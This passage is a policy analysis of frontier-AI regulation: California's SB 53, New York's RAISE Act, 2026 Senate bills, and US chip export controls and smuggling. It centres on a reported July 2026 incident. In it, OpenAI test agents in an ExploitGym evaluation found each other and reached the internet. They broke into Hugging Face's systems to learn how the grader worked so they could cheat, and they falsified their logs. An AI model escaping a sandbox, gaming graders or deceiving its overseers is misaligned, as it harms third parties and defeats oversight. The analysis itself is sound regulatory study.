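Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, regulating the company. They object that SB 1047's compute threshold would have missed some capable models, a weakness it shared with the EU's threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released the month of the veto, was almost certainly below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count a failed training run.

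A company changes more slowly than its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The law could then deal with everything risky the company does, including how it guards its algorithms, vets its staff and uses models internally. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Drugs can be approved one at a time because they rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

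This approach also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model, because a company could report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models. It also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if their duties began only when they found one.

A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms, and courts already have ways to treat linked companies as one. They don't have a similar answer to the risk that dangerous abilities will spread to many smaller developers. If that happens, their approach would still be useful at the frontier but would miss much of the danger.

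### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. His office said the law balances public protection with a thriving industry (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), but elsewhere he said it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

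SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

The revenue test spares small firms, but a company that raises billions from investors, trains an enormous model and sells nothing also escapes the main duties. A threshold based on spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would cover such a company.

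Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally. A "catastrophic risk" here means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

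These duties take SB 53 well beyond regulating use, but they let the company decide most of what it must do. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". The bill makes it harder for a company to break its promises quietly, but it still lets companies do less than their rivals if they promised less.

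The California Legislature capped the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

The state also has no regular way to check that a company is following its framework. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

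Whistleblowers therefore matter a great deal, but the law's protection for them is also narrow. It bars retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who noticed a danger would probably have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts and might not cover a danger that broke no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the protection.

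New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. New York is stricter in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, the penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The main duties begin in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override all three states' laws.

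### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within months it failed to cover the kind of event it was meant to reveal. Mission Local reported that at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators whose access OpenAI had limited.

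The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. A model's escape from control or a theft of its weights counts if someone dies or is injured. Without a death or injury, an incident counts only if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face.

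The rule on deception was the closest fit, since OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The rule excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. The state would still have needed to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

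SB 1047's broader definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk. It is less certain whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonably risky use exempted "reasonable evaluation", but its requirements for security, a safety protocol and audits would still have applied.

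It is hard to tell how well companies have followed the rest of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The frameworks are public, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing anonymised figures on incidents until January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but Mission Local does not say under which law and mentions no penalty under SB 53.

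In August OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had opposed the bill before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), urged California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to improve independent testing. Ball advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

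Newsom's office says SB 53 allows for updates as threats change. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators will have to address that gap themselves.

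## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the Senate bills of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that fell outside California's reporting law began as a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer by themselves. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products.

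Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Stuck agents found a shared internal system where they could leave each other notes, and from there they found a way to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's agreement.

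The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, so that they could cheat without being caught. They had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaw, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the grader would notice and fail them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway.

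Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. They targeted OpenAI's own research systems too. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

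Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own test only after a security alert on 19 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a note to other agents on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared system. They took the system offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The managers handling the problem did not know about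 the message board or understand what it meant.

### An unreleased model under test

The incident is evidence about when to regulate only if the model was unreleased, and most of the agents did run on an unreleased model. METR attributes about 95% of them to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for research, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model.

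METR's evidence for the shares is good. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. But the team had far too much material to read, so it left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and it warns that the copies made mistakes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

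The evidence about OpenAI's intentions is weaker because METR relied on the company's word. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details about how it had trained and used the model. METR did not examine whether the model had contributed to products indirectly, for example by producing training data for other models.

The attack took place during testing, but the problems began in training. The note of 12 May came from an agent in a training run, and agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May. The problems also extended beyond one experimental model. On 19 July, agents running on a second unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared system. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, though its later training differed.

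A rule that takes effect at release would therefore not have applied to the model that did most of the damage. It would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, and might well have worked in that case. METR thinks the public version's filters, which OpenAI had turned off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The incident is a strong argument for rules on how companies train and test models, but it does not show that governments should control inputs, for example by rationing chips. Nothing in either investigation suggests that OpenAI would have avoided the attack with less compute. The company needed a properly sealed test environment and someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the run on 27 June.

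### The warning of January 2025

METR had predicted this kind of failure eighteen months earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). At the time, most companies' safety policies concentrated on tests before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it, which METR said could happen even during training.

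The events of 2026 confirm that last danger. They are not evidence about theft or about misuse by staff, although both remain plausible.

METR accepted that testing before release was probably necessary, and asked companies to do more at earlier stages. It asked them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before many employees use it. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor models in internal use, and tell the public how they make these decisions.

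The advice to test earlier now looks incomplete. OpenAI was testing for a dangerous ability before release, and the test itself caused the harm. In such tests, testers turn off a model's safeguards and tell it to attack something, so a law that only required earlier tests would also bring the danger earlier. The law would also need to specify how companies must isolate the model and who can halt the test. METR's advice on monitoring holds up better, though OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and its staff still misjudged the alarm.

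### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper finished comparing four legal regimes about six months before the attack. They found three gaps in how these regimes deal with internal deployment, and the incident is a good test of each.

The first gap is in scope. One of the four regimes is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill forbids developers to "deploy" a model without taking part in the testing program, but it defines deploying as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Developers would arguably have to hand over material about internal models too, but Kwon and Casper read the bill as having no way to enforce this duty while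 a model stays inside the company.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Only a few employees used OpenAI's research model, but they ran it as a very large number of agents. A regulator could consider that extensive because of the number of agents, while the company could disagree because so few people were involved. New York's law also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which might exclude a model that a Californian company trains and tests in California.

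The second gap is that the laws call for assessing models at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Both state laws leave each company to decide when it has "substantially modified" a model enough to owe a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice calls for an update when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. One of the most important changes in 2026 happened without any modification by OpenAI, when agents that were supposed to be alone found each other. METR judges that together they did things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have done. An assessment of one agent could have been accurate and still missed the danger. Quarterly reports might have missed it too, since only 62 days passed between the first note and the end of the attack on Hugging Face.

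The third gap is regulators' limited knowledge of internal models. California and New York require "summaries" of internal risk assessments, but not the underlying test results. Hawley's bill would let officials obtain code, training data and weights "on request", but they would first have to know there was something to request. Customers and independent researchers can report problems with a public model, but an internal model has no such users to report them. New York will require large developers to register every two years, so the state will know who they are but not which models they are running.

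The incident is a better argument for inspection than for stronger reporting duties. In early July OpenAI's own incident managers did not understand what was happening, so even an honest report of everything they knew would have left out the most important fact. An outsider with access to the agents' records might have noticed it.

### What Washington proposed

Federal policy in the summer of 2026 dealt mostly with the release of models. Executive Order 14409, issued in early June, invited companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before launch. In late July OpenAI was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI was not seeking approval for the model behind most of the attack, because it did not plan to release that model.

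Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a package of AI bills on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. One of them, the Secure AI Act, would make companies give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it "into interstate or foreign commerce". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency could offer advice but could not forbid the release or require fixes. The company could launch after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished.

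The bill defines a frontier model by what the model can do, or could do after modification, rather than by its training compute, so it would avoid the familiar problem of missing small but dangerous models. The minimum fine for withholding access is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year. A court could go higher, but a company with billions in revenue might accept the minimum as a cost of launching early.

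By September, Warner was promoting another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with 45 days of access before release. On 29 September, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Because any one senator can block a request for unanimous consent, the bill's failure gives little indication of how the Senate would vote after a debate.

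**The negotiators' draft.** Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Its terms are known only from people close to the talks. Reuters published their accounts, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised them. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

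The draft would also override state AI laws. California's and New York's laws at least require companies to assess the risks of internal use, so a final text that dealt only with releases could leave internal models less regulated than they are now. Until the negotiators publish a text, nobody can tell whether the duty of care would make up for that loss.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could not take it up until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The White House Accord, which dates from the same day, is a voluntary agreement, so it gives the government no new power to inspect or stop a model. A company that breaks its word faces embarrassment but no fine.

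**Anthropic's draft.** In June, before the attack, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

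Under the Senate negotiators' draft, the government decides and the company has to sue to challenge it, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove its case in court before it can act. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, but "imminent" is a demanding test. Even on 27 June, when OpenAI's agents had already taken over an internal system, the government would have struggled to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen.

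On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation that went further. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block internal training and use as well as releases. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the principles at length. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over it, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure such risks.

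None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Other bills were also pending, including one by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had pressed for a vote on it in September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

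### Which days each proposal covers

In a hypothetical but plausible schedule, a company finishes training a model on day 0 and its staff start using it on day 1. Outside reviewers get access on day 60, and the company releases the model on day 105. The staff therefore have the model 104 days before the public does.

| Proposal | What it provides | Days covered |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government testing | Up to 30 days, from day 75 |
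| Warner's July bill | NSA access, no power to block | At least 21 days, from day 84 |
| Warner's September bill | Access before release | 45 days, from day 60 |
| Hawley's bill | Material on request; no release without taking part | Any day on request, but the ban applies only from day 105 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Power to block release; duty of care | Day 105; the duty of care may apply earlier |
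| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | No day on which the law compels anything |
| Amodei's November principles | Risk assessments; power to block training, internal use or release | Assessments at the start of training and on day 1; blocking at any stage |

Warner's September bill covers more than twice as many days as the July one, but reviewers would still miss the first 59 days of internal use, more than half of the total. The 45 days count back from a release date the company chooses, so reviewers would miss even more if it waited longer to release the model. If it released the model on day 365, its staff would have used the model for 319 days before any reviewer saw it.

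The main lesson is that OpenAI's research model fits the schedule badly. The first warning signs came before day 0, while OpenAI was still training models, and the attack came during testing. The model was never going to be released, so there would have been no day 105, and a period that counts back from release would never have begun. A lawyer could argue that using a model to develop products already introduces it into "commerce", but Warner's July bill reads more naturally as a rule about launches.

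Amodei's proposal comes closest to covering the incident, but it has two weaknesses. First, an assessment at the start of training requires assessors to predict what a model will do before it exists. They could hardly have predicted a message board with 1,200 users, but they could have checked whether agents in training were able to reach each other or the internet, which would have been useful in May. Second, the assessment on day 1 depends on what counts as internal deployment. If testing does not count, a company could run its riskiest experiments after one assessment and before the next. A law based on these principles should explicitly require a separate assessment for any test with the safeguards off.

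### Does existing law already cover this?

There is a respectable argument that Congress does not need to act. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes breaking into computers a crime and lets some victims sue. A company that carelessly lets its software damage someone else's property can face a negligence claim. These laws apply to internal models on the same terms as public ones. They also avoid arguments about thresholds and place no burden on companies that keep their models under control.

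Criminal law looks like the weaker half of this argument. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The computer-crime statute does not require malice, but its main offences require someone to gain access intentionally or knowingly. No one at OpenAI is known to have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and an AI agent cannot be a defendant.

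Negligence fits better because it requires no intent. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have stopped the tests after the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI has supplied much of the evidence, and concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. A lawsuit might be an adequate remedy for an intrusion like this one, although some courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In October, a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

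But damages cover only the harm an accident caused, even if it nearly caused much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which uses the incident to argue for slowing AI development, Amodei (2026) calls the economic damage "minimal" but fears that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. A company that pays a small sum after a minor accident has little financial reason to prepare for a major one, and it might not be able to pay for the damage if one happened.

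Lawsuits also discourage companies from being candid. The public knows about the alarm of 27 June because OpenAI chose to publish it, and a plaintiff's lawyer can read the same report. METR's investigators admit they worried that a harsh account would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. If liability were the only rule, a company that discovered such an attack before its victim did would have a good reason to say nothing. A duty to report would at least make failing to disclose the attack a separate offence.

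## US chip export controls: limiting a rival's compute

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. BIS also writes the rules. These export controls had already been in place for four years when Congress was debating when officials should see a finished model. They are the most ambitious upstream measure in force and the best evidence of what a government can achieve by controlling compute.

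### Which chips and machines need a licence

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). It can do roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. A weaker chip may need one too if its TPP is high for its area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a large one. Some rules also cover memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip fetches data from its memory and matters a great deal for running models.

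| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Approved in August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | BIS decides case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | BIS decides case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | BIS normally refuses |

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. US export controls apply to them through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories can hardly avoid using at least some of these. BIS applied this rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to more chips and machines in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

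Controls on chipmaking machines depend more on allies than controls on chips do. The US negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, so that their restrictions would roughly match its own. Because so few companies make the best machines, agreement among these three governments covers most of the market for them.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, partly because of how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year after the first rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory.

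In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and added 140 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a list of buyers who need special permission. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

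The Biden administration's last major step was the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which would have applied worldwide. Eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced licences and limits on total computing power, and China would almost certainly have been refused. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

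Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for the H20. By August it had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China and began deciding case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and may ship China at most half as many of each chip as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's performance.

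The latest change came on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files reports.

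The combined rules can, oddly, be stricter for a Chinese company's data centres abroad than for those in China. BIS reviews applications for H200s case by case if the company wants them for a data centre in Shanghai, but applies a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where chips ended up. It estimates that China received about 10% of the compute added since 2022 and the United States 72%.

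ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100s), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. A separate ChinaTalk analysis started from the work that China's AI industry needs to do and reached almost the same number, although ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

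The controls are only one reason for this small share. American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway, because they have more money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 also kept chips out of China.

The best evidence that the controls matter is the price of smuggled chips. They can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025. But we can't infer from either fact what China's share of compute would have been without the controls.

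### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute but 3% of the world's. So smuggling has substantially weakened the controls without bringing China's compute anywhere near that of the United States.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this number for false or exaggerated allegations and scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

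The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of 700,000 and an even wider range.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in the list of allegations. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, although in the indictment they explicitly identify only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse, the total capacity on the list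 would shrink by more than a third.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI drew on it for its own count of dealers.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has a larger and more recent figure of chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is about the power draw of 1.2 million H100s.

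Tighter export controls make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to changes in the controls. Unless enforcement improves each time the controls tighten, smuggling offsets some of their intended effect.

### Renting chips abroad, and checking customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted to use an H100 could rent one in Malaysia instead of smuggling it into China. Only data crossed the border. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling cloud computing is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

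The new rule applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with Chinese parents. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips for that purpose needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites that work together as a single system count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between linked buildings.

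At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips without a licence. But the same chips could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in under six months, so a company with the necessary expertise could still train a fairly capable model without crossing the threshold.

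Providers can comply only if they know who their customers are, so they need "know your customer" checks like those banks use against money laundering. Before renting out a large cluster, the provider identifies the customer and its ultimate owner, and adds up the compute that related companies are using. If the customer has a Chinese parent company and the total is too high, the provider must get a licence or cut off the customer. The January rule already requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their own remote users in a similar way.

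These checks have an advantage over controls on the chips themselves because a provider can disconnect a customer in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip from a data centre in China. They also affect few people if they apply only to very large customers, and a provider can usually check ownership without reading anyone's data.

Front companies are the obvious weakness. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site, but Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted. A cloud provider also has a financial reason not to investigate a good customer too closely, particularly when the provider's liability depends on what it knew.

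The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. To apply the exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is running, so it must either take the customer's word for it or inspect the workload.

The rule may also move computing to places where American officials can see even less. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad. SemiAnalysis also says the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. Some of that business would have gone through providers that could have checked their customers and cut off their access.

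### Chips made in China

China's domestic chips have not filled the gap left by US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

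The controls are a more convincing cause here. Huawei has money, customers and government support, but its manufacturers cannot buy the best lithography machines or freely import advanced memory. Chinese companies have also preferred Nvidia's weaker chips when they could get them. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

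The controls on manufacturing also have gaps. The Congressional Research Service found that in September 2025, Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still not on the Entity List and could buy American chipmaking equipment. Companies that expect a new rule can also stockpile while BIS writes it. Under terms that China's antitrust regulator set in 2020, Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

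### Nine times the compute, a few months' lead

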